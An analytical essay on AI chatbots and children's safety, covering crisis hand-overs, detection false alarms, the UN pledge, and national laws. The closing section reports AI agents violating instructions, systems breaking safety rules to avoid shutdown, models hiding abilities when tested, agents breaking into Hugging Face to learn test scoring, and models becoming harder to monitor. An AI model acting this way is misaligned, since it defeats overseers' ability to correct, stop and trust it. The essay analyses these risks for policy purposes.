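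OpenAI's plans for contacting emergency services are much less clear. In *Introducing parental controls* (2025), it said it was still working out when to do so, for example if a life was in imminent danger and it couldn't reach a parent. ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said alerting the authorities may be "reasonable" when minors express suicidal intent. It also reports that California was moving to make chatbots refer suicidal users to emergency help. The current help page tells parents to call emergency services themselves if they think their child is in immediate danger.

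### How well chatbots respond

The table shows results from OpenAI's own tests of conversations about suicide and self-harm. The first two rows come from *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) and the other two from the company's 2026 update on recognising context.

| What OpenAI tested | Who or what graded it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 difficult conversations | Software | 91% of replies met OpenAI's standard, up from 77% for the previous GPT-5 |
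| 630 replies to difficult conversations | Psychiatrists and psychologists | 52% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o |
| Long conversations in which the risk emerged gradually | OpenAI's internal evaluation | Safe replies improved by 50% |
| Risk spread over several conversations | OpenAI's internal evaluation | Safe replies improved by 39% |

These are real improvements, but the last two rows don't show how often ChatGPT still fails. A 50% improvement could take the share of safe replies from 40% to 60%, or from 60% to 90%. The 91% in the first row is more informative, but OpenAI deliberately chose difficult conversations, so the failure rate for ordinary replies about self-harm may not be 9%. OpenAI also wrote the standard, designed the tests and published the results, and none of these figures are specifically about children.

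Deciding what counts as a good reply is difficult. When two of OpenAI's clinicians judged the same reply, they agreed on whether it was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. Two people tossing coins would agree 50% of the time. A regulator enforcing the third rule would have to choose a standard that many competent professionals would dispute.

The best independent evidence comes from Mock and colleagues, who tested chatbots with simulated teenagers. Even chatbots with instructions written for teenagers failed about half the time on indirect signs of suicide risk. Those signs matter most for a hand-over, because a chatbot can't refer a child to a person if it hasn't detected the child's distress.

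Parental alerts have had much less outside testing. In *ChatGPT Safety Notifications*, Nelson (2026) described repeatedly using explicit language on a linked teenager's account to try to trigger an alert, but none came. This is weak evidence, since the test was small and informal, the company that published it had a commercial interest in the result, and OpenAI's reviewers may have realised that no child was in danger. Still, it shows why an overseer would want to test the whole process, from the chatbot's reply to the message on a parent's phone.

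### Why most alarms would be false

Distress of the most serious kind is rare among the enormous number of conversations that people have with chatbots. This creates the same problem as searching for new abuse images among millions of innocent pictures. Suppose children hold a million conversations with a chatbot, and 1,500 of them show real distress. A detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

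- It finds 1,350 of the 1,500 conversations and misses 150.
- It also flags 9,985 of the other 998,500.
- Of its 11,335 alarms, about 12% are right.

The figure of 1,500 in a million is hypothetical, but it matches OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The share of conversations is probably lower, since someone in crisis may also use ChatGPT for unrelated things that week. If only 300 conversations in a million showed real distress, fewer than 3% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. If the rule also covered milder distress, a larger share of alarms would be correct, because there would be many more real cases to find.

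Whether 12% is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. If the chatbot asks the child whether she is all right and shows her a helpline number, it bothers about seven children unnecessarily for each one it finds who needs help, which seems a minor harm. But if every alarm closed the conversation and alerted a parent, the same detector would do this to nearly 10,000 children who didn't need it. Some of them would be writing a sad story or studying *Romeo and Juliet*, and they might learn to avoid certain words even when they mean them.

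Human review makes stronger responses easier to justify. If trained reviewers read all 11,335 flagged conversations, they might recognise 95% of the real cases and wrongly confirm 5% of the false ones. They would then pass on about 1,280 real cases and 500 false ones, so about 72% of the alerts would be right. But they would miss nearly 70 more children in distress. At five minutes per conversation, the review would take about 945 hours, and strangers would see thousands of private conversations that turned out to be harmless.

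When OpenAI introduced alerts to parents, it accepted some false alarms, saying it was better to act than to stay silent. That is reasonable when the parent is kind and the alert is discreet. Sending police to the child's home would require much stronger evidence.

### Whether the chatbot should stop

The argument for ending the conversation is that a chatbot can do more harm if it keeps talking. Its safeguards may weaken as the exchange gets longer, and the child may enjoy talking to it so much that they never call anyone. The Raine family alleges that OpenAI put continued engagement ahead of their son's safety. A company that earns money from use, or hopes to, shouldn't be the only judge of whether a distressed child should keep talking to its chatbot.

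Ending the conversation abruptly could also do harm. A girl who has just told a chatbot something she has never told anyone may take this as proof that nobody wants to hear it. She is then alone with the thought, or she opens another chatbot with fewer safeguards. In OpenAI's announcement of its alerts for adults, Arthur Evans, who heads the American Psychological Association, called social connection "a powerful protective factor, especially during periods of emotional distress." Evans was speaking of connection to trusted people, so his remark doesn't show that talking to software protects anyone, but it does suggest that a chatbot shouldn't end the conversation before a person arrives.

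OpenAI's practice conflicts with a literal reading of "stop". Clinicians helped OpenAI write model replies, including a published one to a frightened user who believes aircraft are stealing his thoughts. The reply refers him to a professional, a friend, a doctor and the 988 line, then continues, "Let's keep talking." OpenAI has a commercial interest in longer conversations, but a good counsellor might well use the same words.

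The most sensible reading of the rule is that the *ordinary* conversation must stop. The chatbot would drop the essay, the role-play or the debate about whether life is worth living. It would refuse dangerous requests but stay in the chat, sending only short, plain messages until a person answered. If the child kept returning to the dangerous subject, the chatbot could refuse to discuss it without ending the chat. This approach would still need testing, and a company would have to find out what happened to the children afterwards, which it can't do from chat records alone.

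### Who answers

Any version of the rule fails if no person is available to answer the child. Guterres addressed his proposal to the whole world, but many countries have no free, 24-hour helpline for children. The directory that OpenAI recommends to parents lists crisis support in "many countries and regions", which leaves children elsewhere without a number. If a chatbot stopped talking to a child at night in a place with no helpline, the child would lose the only reply they were getting.

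The demand could also be very large. In February 2026 OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users. If its earlier estimate of 0.15% still held, about 1.35 million people a week, most of them presumably adults, would have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Even a small share of them could overwhelm a helpline that relies on volunteers. If chatbots transferred every alarm automatically, the detector in the example would send counsellors about seven children who didn't need them for each one who did, and the child who did would have to wait in the same queue. Guterres didn't say who should pay for the extra counsellors. It would be fair for the companies whose products generate the calls to cover much of the cost.

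Parents are the other obvious people to contact, but many can't be reached. An alert works only if the parent and teenager have linked their accounts, and a parent who doesn't know about the chatbot won't do that.

Some children are in danger from a parent. A boy who tells ChatGPT that he wants to die because of what his father does to him could be in more danger once his father receives an alert, even one without a transcript. He can unlink the accounts, but his father gets a message about that too. OpenAI's help page describes no exception for such cases. A human reviewer might spot the problem and hold the alert back, but only if the boy has mentioned the abuse in the conversation the reviewer sees.

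Adults who use ChatGPT can choose whom it alerts, but teenagers can link only to a parent or guardian. OpenAI could let teenagers name a second adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, and alert that person instead when home may be unsafe. Some children would choose badly, and some parents would object to being bypassed. But the third rule requires "real human support" and doesn't require it to come from a parent.

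## Which pledges and laws bind AI companies

The AI Child Safety Pledge does not yet bind anyone. Guterres announced it in Geneva on 6 July, but it still seems to have no final text, signatories, deadline or monitoring body. The French Foreign Ministry said in July that the pledge would "find its place" in the work of a new coalition of states. Governments will discuss it there, but the ministry's statement does not specify what the pledge will require of companies.

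It isn't clear whether companies or governments should sign the pledge. Its three rules describe what companies would do, but UNRIC reported that Guterres wanted nations to adopt it. A company that signed would be promising to change its own product, while a government would presumably be promising to make companies change theirs, which would require a law.

Several governments already have such laws, which differ a good deal. Guterres warned in Geneva that "a patchwork of incompatible rules" raises costs and protects no one. The claim that it protects no one goes too far, since a teenager in California now has legal rights against a chatbot company that teenagers in most countries lack.

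### The coalition, the July appeal and the G7

The Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection in the Age of Artificial Intelligence, which is supposed to take up the pledge, began on 7 July with 17 or 18 states. UN News' *New coalition puts children’s rights at the centre of the AI age* (2026) names 17, and the French list adds Malta. UNICEF's *Coalition launched to advance children's rights in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) also counts 17 but includes Sweden, which is on neither of the other lists. Membership of a treaty would be clearer, because each state has to deposit a signed document.

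The coalition has grown since then. In September its co-chairs (France, Spain, Kenya and Australia) presented a roadmap with the support of 26 states and eight UN bodies, according to *Lancement de la feuille de route de la coalition pour les droits* (2026), a statement from the French president's office. Neither the United States nor China, where most leading AI companies have their headquarters, was a founding member.

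Coalition members have promised to share evidence and to bring children's views into the design and oversight of AI. UN News describes listening to children as a legal obligation. The Convention on the Rights of the Child does impose that obligation on states that have ratified it, including every UN member except the United States, but the coalition adds no penalty for ignoring it.

The *Joint Statement* (2026) that the 5Rights Foundation coordinated before the Geneva meeting asks for much more. It calls on governments to pass laws containing ten measures. The central one is precertification, under which a company would have to show that its system is safe and respects children's rights before selling it. This would apply to systems that "affect" children as well as those that children use, so it could cover software that marks exams or helps a council decide which families to investigate.

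The appeal also covers AI designed to act like a friend, which Guterres's rules don't specifically address. It would ban manipulative designs that foster unhealthy dependency, including human-like chatbots, "unless and until" companies can show that they respect children's rights and safety. Regulators normally have to show that a product is dangerous before removing it, but here the burden of proof would fall on the company. Other measures include remedies for children whose rights a company has violated, and limits on training AI with children's images and voices.

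After the meeting, 5Rights Foundation counted more than 120 supporting organisations and experts and called the governments' new commitments a "direct outcome" of its advocacy. The campaign may well have helped, but the states agreed to form a coalition, not to pass the ten measures.

Children seem to have somewhat different priorities from the adults. In a consultation of more than 1,100 children from 49 countries, which 5Rights helped coordinate, their biggest worry, cited by 68%, was algorithms spreading fake information. They also thought AI companies had the greatest responsibility for making AI safe.

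France pursued the same subject through its 2026 G7 presidency and says it made online child protection a priority for the group's leaders. This led to a set of principles from the digital ministers in June and, according to 5Rights Foundation, a call by the leaders for technology companies to build in stronger protections. Neither creates a legal duty. Still, the G7 includes the United States, so the principles have at least reached the government with the most influence over the largest AI companies.

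### What governments and companies signed in Paris

The Paris Peace Forum's *Children First Declaration* (2026), launched on 10 November, is mostly about dangers to children other than AI. It opens with the almost five million children who die each year before their fifth birthday, and with hunger, displacement and deaths in childbirth. It says that digital environments increasingly shape how children learn and develop, and that growing up in an unsafe one can affect a child for life. It describes its shared ambition as "country-led", which leaves each government to choose its own measures.

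Sources in the French president's office said beforehand that the declaration would address states, international organisations and companies. The National reported that the United Arab Emirates was among dozens of countries signing a declaration on AI safety for children. This may be the same text or a separate French one. Either would be a political statement, which can embarrass a government that later does nothing but gives regulators no power to inspect or fine an AI company.

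Companies signed a different document, the Charter of Engagement for Safer AI for Children (Élysée, *Charte d’engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus sûre pour les enfants*, 2026). It sets out shared principles, but much of it, including both annexes, concerns research. Before the forum, Aristegui Noticias reported that the companies would help pay for better evaluation methods, give researchers access to data and support independent studies. OpenAI and Anthropic planned to sign, and OpenAI has confirmed that it did.

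The charter may be weaker than Macron suggested. According to Le Courrier de France's *Enfants et IA* (2026), he said on 9 November that companies would accept the principle of "pré-certification", but the word "certification" doesn't appear in the charter. The article says companies test their own products before release "lorsque cela est pertinent" (where relevant). The newspaper is written entirely by AI, so its account needs checking against the charter. If that account is right, the charter falls well short of Guterres's first rule, because a company could decide that a test wasn't relevant.

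Voluntary pledges have a mixed record. They don't apply to companies that haven't signed up and do little about those that break them. The Star's *Tech giants agree to child safety principles around generative AI* (2024) reported that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that agreed in April 2024 to principles, drawn up by two non-profit groups, against AI-made child sexual abuse material. Amazon later scanned its training data, which is the kind of work such principles are meant to encourage. But less than two years after the announcement, Grok was altering photographs on a public social network to undress children.

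### California and other American states

California was one of the first places to write specific duties for companion chatbots into law. Its Senate Bill 243 (SB 243), in force since 1 January 2026, covers chatbots that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. The definition is broad enough to include a general-purpose assistant, though the law exempts customer-service bots and some video game characters.

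A company may not run such a chatbot in California unless it has a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts and self-harm, which must include referring the user to a crisis service. It also has to publish the procedure. If the company knows that a user is under 18, it has three further duties:

- It must tell the child that they are talking to AI.
- It must remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human.
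- It must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from showing them sexually explicit images or encouraging them to take part in sexual conduct.

Because the law uses the word "knows", a company that never asks its users' ages might escape the duties towards children, which gives it a reason not to ask. Another California law requires operating systems to pass a user's age bracket to apps from January 2027, which should make it harder for companies to claim they didn't know.

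SB 243 relies on private lawsuits for enforcement. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, and can ask a judge to order the company to comply. No court seems to have decided a case under the law yet. Families may struggle to bring one because proving a violation could require chat logs and company records they don't have. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made.

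New York's companion law took effect slightly earlier, in November 2025. It requires crisis referrals and regular reminders for users of any age, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 per day of violation. Washington and Oregon passed laws in 2026 that take effect in January 2027. Washington's requires hourly reminders for minors and bans some techniques that chatbots use to keep children talking. The ban addresses the problem of machines posing as friends more directly than SB 243 does, since a lonely child can easily dismiss a reminder and keep talking.

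So far, states have done more with older laws against misleading the public, as in this year's suits against OpenAI by Florida and eight other states.

### Federal law and the threat to state rules

The United States has no general federal law on children and chatbots, but its strict criminal laws on child sexual abuse material can cover AI-made images. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, real or fake, without their consent. Since May 2026 it has required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer regulator, enforces the removal duty. In September 2025 the FTC also ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots, though such an inquiry carries no penalty by itself.

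The GUARD Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would go much further. It would ban companies from offering AI companions to minors and require them to verify every user's age.

Other politicians want Congress to override state AI laws, a step called pre-emption. The Senate rejected a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He also asked officials to draft a federal law that would replace many state rules but leave child-safety laws alone. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so the laws in California and New York stay in force unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down.

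The federal government has preferred voluntary commitments to laws for the largest AI developers. Duball reported on 30 September 2026, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, that the country would keep to self-regulation. Six companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, signed a four-point plan that emphasises independent audits and internal controls. The plan isn't specifically about children. Independent audits are close to the oversight that Guterres wants, but a company could stop them without breaking the law because the commitment is only "morally binding".

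### The European Union and Britain

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities people have because of their age. The ban has applied since February 2025 to any company that sells or uses AI in the EU, wherever it is based. A regulator has to show that the system exploits such a vulnerability and seriously distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. European Commission guidance gives the example of an AI toy that keeps children interested by setting them increasingly risky challenges.

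That example is an easy case. The ban would be much harder to apply to a companion chatbot that tells a fourteen-year-old it will miss her, because a regulator would have to show that the message distorted her behaviour and was likely to cause significant harm. This would be difficult to show because the evidence on companionship and loneliness is limited. National authorities enforce the ban and can impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

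In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to add to the AI Act a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and set 2 December 2026 as the deadline for companies to comply. The ban is the closest match to the pledge's second rule. The EU is also working on a Kids Act, which could eventually cover some of what the AI Act leaves out.

Data protection law has produced a clearer penalty for a companion chatbot than the AI Act has. Italy's data protection authority fined Luka €5 million in 2025, partly because its companion chatbot, Replika, had no effective way to check users' ages.

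Britain's Online Safety Act came before most companion chatbots and covers only some of them. It applies to a chatbot if users can share its output with each other, if it searches several websites, or if it can produce pornography. A chatbot that does none of these things and only talks privately with one person can fall outside the Act, although a lonely child may use that kind most. The government said in February 2026 that it would close this gap by making all chatbots follow the Act's rules on illegal content. Those rules would cover abuse images, but they would not stop a chatbot from discouraging a child from seeing her friends.

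Services within the Act must assess their risks to children, remove illegal material and keep children away from pornography and content that encourages suicide. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It is investigating X over Grok, and it has opened an investigation into Novi, which runs an AI companion service, over age checks for pornographic content. In November 2025 it fined the company behind a "nudify" site £50,000 for failing to check ages. The fine was far below the legal maximum, but the company was very small.

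### Australia and China

Australia regulates companion chatbots through industry codes. Companies draft the codes, which become enforceable once the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, decides they give enough protection and registers them. Since March 2026 the codes have required companies whose chatbots could discuss sex, self-harm or suicide in harmful ways to check users' ages and keep that material from children. Separate standards require services, including some AI generators and websites that distribute AI models, to act against child sexual abuse material. Penalties can reach A$49.5 million.

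eSafety started using its powers before the chatbot codes took effect. In October 2025 it ordered four companion chatbot companies, including Character Technologies, to explain how they protect children. A company whose "nudify" services people had used on Australian schoolchildren withdrew from the country after eSafety warned it. This protected children in Australia, but the company could still serve customers elsewhere.

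China has probably gone furthest in regulating chatbots' personalities. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025, and the final rules took effect in July 2026. They cover services that imitate a human personality and offer emotional interaction. Companies may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative. If a user threatens suicide, the company must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The draft also required a person to take over the conversation, which comes closer to Guterres's third rule than any American or European law.

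Large services in China must also assess their own safety and submit the results to the regulator, which can order a company to suspend its service. This resembles the oversight in the first rule, but Chinese regulators also use such reviews to check that AI follows the government's political line. The same procedure may therefore make a chatbot safer for children and also censor it. Outsiders would also struggle to check how consistently the regulator applies the rules.

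### How much of the pledge is already law

| Law | Child-specific tests and independent oversight | Sexual images of children | Crisis hand-over |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | No | Not in this law, but other criminal laws apply | Partly: referral to a crisis service |
| New York companion law | No | Not in this law | Partly: referral to a crisis service |
| US federal law | No | Largely: criminal bans, duties to report and remove | No |
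| EU AI Act | No general duty for chatbots | Largely: ban on systems that generate them | No |
| UK Online Safety Act | Partly: companies assess their own risks | Largely, for services within the Act | No |
| Australian codes and standards | Partly: companies assess their own risks | Largely, for services they cover | No |
| China's rules on human-like AI | Partly: regulator reviews large services | Largely, through bans on obscene content | Mostly: intervention and contact with a guardian |

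The second rule is the closest to being law almost everywhere, probably because hardly anyone defends these images. The first rule is the furthest from being law. Most of these laws let a company release a chatbot and deal with problems afterwards, and where they require an assessment, the company usually carries it out itself. No law in the table requires both independent child-specific testing and proof of safety before release.

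The American state laws may be weaker in practice than they look in the crisis column, because a company can comply by showing a helpline number.

### Banning children or changing the product

China's ban on virtual partners for minors and the GUARD Act are meant to keep children away from some AI products. There is a wider dispute about whether governments should do this or require safer products. Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026) reports that Macron supported bans the day before the Paris forum, telling the newspaper Les Echos that if some uses of AI put children at risk, "il faut l'interdire" (it must be banned). The European Parliament had already backed a minimum age of 16 for AI companions and social media in a nonbinding vote in November 2025.

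A ban doesn't depend on a test that might miss the worst failures, parents can understand it, and it protects children while researchers find out what companion chatbots do to them. Some companies have accepted the argument for a ban in their own products. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

Much of the argument against social media bans rests on children's rights. The Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children a right to seek information, express themselves and have their views heard on matters that affect them. In May 2026, four experts on free expression from the UN, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, the Organization of American States and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights applied these rights to the internet. Their *Joint Declaration on the Right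 to Freedom of Expression* (2026) warns that blanket bans on social media accounts may restrict children's expression too much, especially for those with no offline alternative.

The warning is about social media, but the declaration's test for restrictions also covers AI. A restriction must have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate. A ban on romantic role-play with twelve-year-olds would probably pass easily, but a ban on all chatbots for under-18s would probably fail, because it would also stop a seventeen-year-old from revising biology or asking about an embarrassing medical condition.

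The declaration also identifies a problem with rules that depend on parental consent. Many children have controlling or violent parents, and the experts say a parent's role shouldn't unduly prevent a child from finding independent help. For example, a gay teenager in a hostile family might have a particular need for a chatbot's information but find it especially hard to ask permission to use one.

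The experts still want governments to require safe design and enforce it through independent bodies. They say that relying too much on chatbots for companionship may distort children's view of relationships. They also support a complete ban on sexual images of children, with criminal penalties where appropriate, because they think safe design alone won't be enough.

In October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 and, on the same day, vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred companion chatbots for children if they were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. He was concerned that the stricter bill might unintentionally ban minors from using conversational AI altogether. It probably would have had that effect, given how often current chatbots fail safety tests. Supporters of the bill could reply that children shouldn't be using chatbots that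 can't meet its standard.

Bans on use by children also depend on age checks, which some children will get round. Safer defaults protect those children too. But design rules are harder to write and enforce. For example, under a rule against fostering unhealthy dependency, a regulator would have to decide whether a friendly good-morning message breaks the rule.

A compromise is to ban particular chatbot features for children and leave the rest available. A chatbot could help a fourteen-year-old with algebra and talk to her about a quarrel with a friend, but it could not play her boyfriend or plead with her to stay when she says goodbye. This seems the most defensible approach at present, because it removes features with little obvious benefit for a child and doesn't require governments to settle whether chatbots are good or bad for children in general. It would still miss harms that come from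 ordinary conversation, so it can't replace testing.

### Free speech and innovation

In the United States, AI companies can challenge child-safety laws under the Constitution. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, holding that games count as speech and that children have free-speech rights. In 2025 the Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to verify users' ages, because states may keep such material from children. Restrictions on companion chatbots fall between these two cases. A ban on sexual role-play with minors would probably survive a challenge, but a ban on every emotional conversation would be much more likely to be struck down.

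Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's replies count as speech. The judge in the *Garcia* case wasn't prepared to treat them as speech at an early stage, and the case ended before any higher court could rule. If later courts decide that they are speech, rules about how a product works, such as crisis referrals or limits on reminders to come back, may survive legal challenges more easily than rules about which subjects it can discuss.

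The companies' other main objection is that regulation slows useful products and costs small developers the most. A start-up that wants to offer a reading tutor worldwide might need one age check for Australia, another for Britain and a security assessment for China. Guterres's complaint about incompatible rules partly supports this objection, but he proposes common rules rather than fewer rules.

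OpenAI says it supports "strong, enforceable protections" for young people, including safeguards by default, tools for parents and regular risk assessments, as long as children keep access to tools for learning and creativity. Laws like these would largely require what OpenAI says it already does, and a company of its size can afford to comply more easily than a new competitor can. The rules may still be good, but lawmakers have reason to ask smaller developers and child-safety groups what is missing from them.

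5Rights says safety and innovation are compatible. Leanda Barrington-Leach, its executive director, said the children it consulted "aren't asking us to block AI innovation" but want to change the incentives that produce unsafe systems. A company that spends an extra three months making its chatbot safer for children now risks losing them to a rival that doesn't. Requiring every company to pass the same test would remove this disadvantage, at least in countries that enforced it.

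## The warning that AI could escape human control

Guterres also warned in his Paris statement that AI could escape human control, a danger that rules about children's chatbots would do little to address. ABC Color gives only EFE's paraphrase of this warning. People use "escape human control" for at least three different situations that call for different remedies, so it matters which one he meant.

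### What "escaping control" can mean

In the mildest sense, AI escapes control when companies release it faster than governments can write laws for it. Britain's Online Safety Act, for example, can fail to cover a chatbot that only talks privately with one person. The chatbot's operator can still change it or switch it off, so a new law could restore control.

People can also lose control by handing their decisions to machines. Suppose a hospital lets software choose which patients get its last intensive-care beds, and after a few months the doctors stop questioning the choices. The software works as its makers intended, but the doctors no longer make the decisions. A law could require a doctor to approve every choice, but it would achieve little if the doctor was tired and approved them all.

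Most alarmingly, a system may act against its operators' instructions. An AI agent is a program that plans and carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser. An engineer might tell an agent not to change a database, and the agent might change it anyway because that helps it finish the job. Researchers usually mean such cases when they talk about loss of control. A law alone can't fix this, because the company may not know how to make the agent obey.

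These situations can lead to one another. If a hospital has let software make decisions for years and no law requires anyone to check it, a system that stops following its instructions could go unnoticed for a long time. Criminals who use AI for fraud or cyberattacks are a separate problem, because they are still in control of their systems. UNRIC quotes the UN's Scientific Panel as warning of catastrophic harm from AI "either on its own or due to malicious users", and only harm that AI causes "on its own" involves loss of control.

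In Paris, Guterres wanted governance before AI escapes human control, which puts the escape in the future. He had said in July that the laws had already fallen behind, so if EFE paraphrased him accurately, he probably meant people handing over decisions or systems that disobey, rather than outdated laws.

### From Geneva to the General Assembly

Guterres's speech in Geneva on 6 July was mostly about slow governments and people who hand over too much to AI. He said that AI systems were writing code, acting online and "making choices with less and less human oversight", and that institutions built for machines that follow commands were "not ready for machines that decide". But a machine can make decisions without disobeying, as when a bank's software decides on loans within the rules the bank has given it.

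The remedy Guterres proposed in Geneva also fits the worry about handing decisions to machines. In justice, healthcare and policing, he said, "machines can inform, but humans must decide". He used "vibe-coding", the programmers' term for letting AI write software without looking closely at the result, to describe a wider temptation to trust the machine and hope for the best. He came closest to the idea of machines disobeying people when he warned that later generations may no longer be able to decide how people and machines live together.

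Five days earlier, at the launch of the Panel's first report in New York, Guterres had told governments, "Do not wait". He said that the longer AI advanced without shared rules, the less say they and their citizens would have in the outcome (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026).

By September his language was stronger. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported that at a press conference on the 16th he named "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats. In Geneva he had used "runaway" to describe the speed of AI's progress, but now he used it to describe AI itself. EFE's *Guterres pide responsabilidad a los gobiernos y una visión global* (2026) translates the word as "desbocada", which describes a bolting horse and so suggests disobedience, though EFE's translator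 may have chosen that image.

In writing about AI, "existential" usually describes a threat to humanity's survival or its whole future. Guterres was probably using the word more broadly, for the gravest problems in general. The other two threats on his list were the climate crisis and deepening inequality, and inequality doesn't threaten to wipe out humanity. It would therefore be a mistake to read him as predicting extinction.

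His main evidence that day was the alarm among people who build AI. Some of them wanted a pause, he said, and many wanted guardrails. They know the technology better than anyone at the UN does, but they aren't neutral. A warning that a product is dangerously powerful can also advertise it, and strict rules may hurt smaller rivals more. But a company that asks for a slower pace could lose money if it gets one. Such requests were becoming more common, according to CNA's *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down* (2026). The headline indicates that Trump had played down the risk before Guterres spoke.

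Guterres did not call for a pause himself. He said that voluntary pauses would not address the problem if they were "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied". When one company stops alone, its rivals catch up, so it has a reason to start again quickly. If nobody outside can check, it could announce a halt and carry on in another data centre. AsiaOne's *UN chief urges global AI co-operation* (2026) quotes him describing the pressure behind this as "a race to the bottom on AI safety". The same pressure penalises a company for spending three extra months making a chatbot safer for children.

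On 22 September, Guterres gave his last address to the General Assembly. *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (Slodkowski, 2026) reported that he asked the countries leading in AI to share information about new safety risks, cooperate on testing and work towards common safeguards and a framework for managing risk. He also asked for "the responsible pacing of AI", which could mean anything from an international halt to slightly longer testing before release.

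Guterres had asked companies in July to protect children, but he directed these requests at states, mainly the United States and China. The Panel estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. Chinese President Xi Jinping did not attend the meeting.

### The Scientific Panel's first report

The Panel's 40 experts are much more explicit than Guterres about AI systems that disobey instructions. In the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published on 1 July, they write that current oversight cannot adequately manage the growing risk of losing control of AI agents. They find "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions" and say that evidence of violations is accumulating. In laboratories, some systems have broken their safety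 instructions to avoid being shut down.

The Panel's case begins with the speed of progress. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The Panel also cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months, measured by how long the tasks take a person. If leading systems can do a one-hour task today, in a year they would be able to do tasks of about three hours at the slower rate and eight hours at the faster one.

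Developers also use AI to build its successors. They were reportedly using it to write 75% of their new code when the Panel published. Some forecasters expect this to speed up progress further. The Panel thinks it makes a loss of control more likely, because systems that might eventually outsmart people would be harder to control.

Methods of checking AI have not improved as fast as AI itself. Developers design most of the safety tests for their own systems, and government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. Drug makers and aircraft manufacturers face independent assessment. The Panel argues that without something similar for AI, the public depends largely on developers' goodwill.

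The tests are also becoming less reliable. A model's training data may have included the answers, or the model may detect that it is being tested. It could then hide a dangerous ability, whether or not anyone instructed it to, so passing a safety test would be weak evidence that it is safe.

The Panel found that putting a human reviewer at the end of a process, or at every step, "does not automatically improve outcomes", which complicates Guterres's rule that humans must decide. It would rather have people concentrate on work that involves great uncertainty or ethical judgement, or that software can't yet check. Nobody has yet turned "human oversight" into a requirement that an inspector could measure, for instance by specifying how quickly a person must be able to intervene and whether they can undo what the system has done.

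Governments therefore face what the Panel calls an evidence dilemma. They can act now on thin evidence, or wait for better evidence and perhaps find it is too late. More than 40 types of governance instrument already exist, from binding laws to companies' codes of ethics, but hardly anyone measures whether they work.

The United Nations report represents a "broad consensus", and the Panel doesn't expect any member to endorse every point. The experts say the gap between capabilities and risk management "may" lead to catastrophe, but give no probability or date. They describe the risks from many agents interacting as poorly understood, and leave out military AI because it is outside their mandate. The first comprehensive report will follow in 2027, according to the press release from the United Nations (2026).

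The Reuters journalist Olivia Le Poidevin put the warning slightly differently, reporting that the Panel warned there are no guarantees against catastrophic harm. That is a fair account, but we can't tell from the lack of a guarantee how likely the harm is. Nobody can guarantee that a new airliner won't crash either, but engineers can estimate how often it will, and a regulator can decide whether that rate is acceptable. Nobody can yet make a comparable estimate for AI agents, which seems to me a more serious gap than the missing guarantee.

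### The incidents and pauses of 2026

The Panel's report was soon out of date because, in the month it came out, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mostly to learn how the test was scored.

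OpenAI has also paused some of its work twice. On 18 August it announced a two-week halt to some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success, as Axios (August 2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...*. From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now trains such models without live internet access and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

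The UK AI Security Institute (December 2026) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that the most capable models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. In July the Panel had called written reasoning a promising way to look for hidden dangerous behaviour, as long as it was legible and honest. The institute found that other methods can't yet fully replace written reasoning for this purpose.

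Loss of control can mean a failure to direct, correct or stop a system. OpenAI had failed to direct its models reliably, but it could evidently still stop them, since it did so twice. This is less serious than the runaway machine in Guterres's September speech, but more serious than an outdated law.

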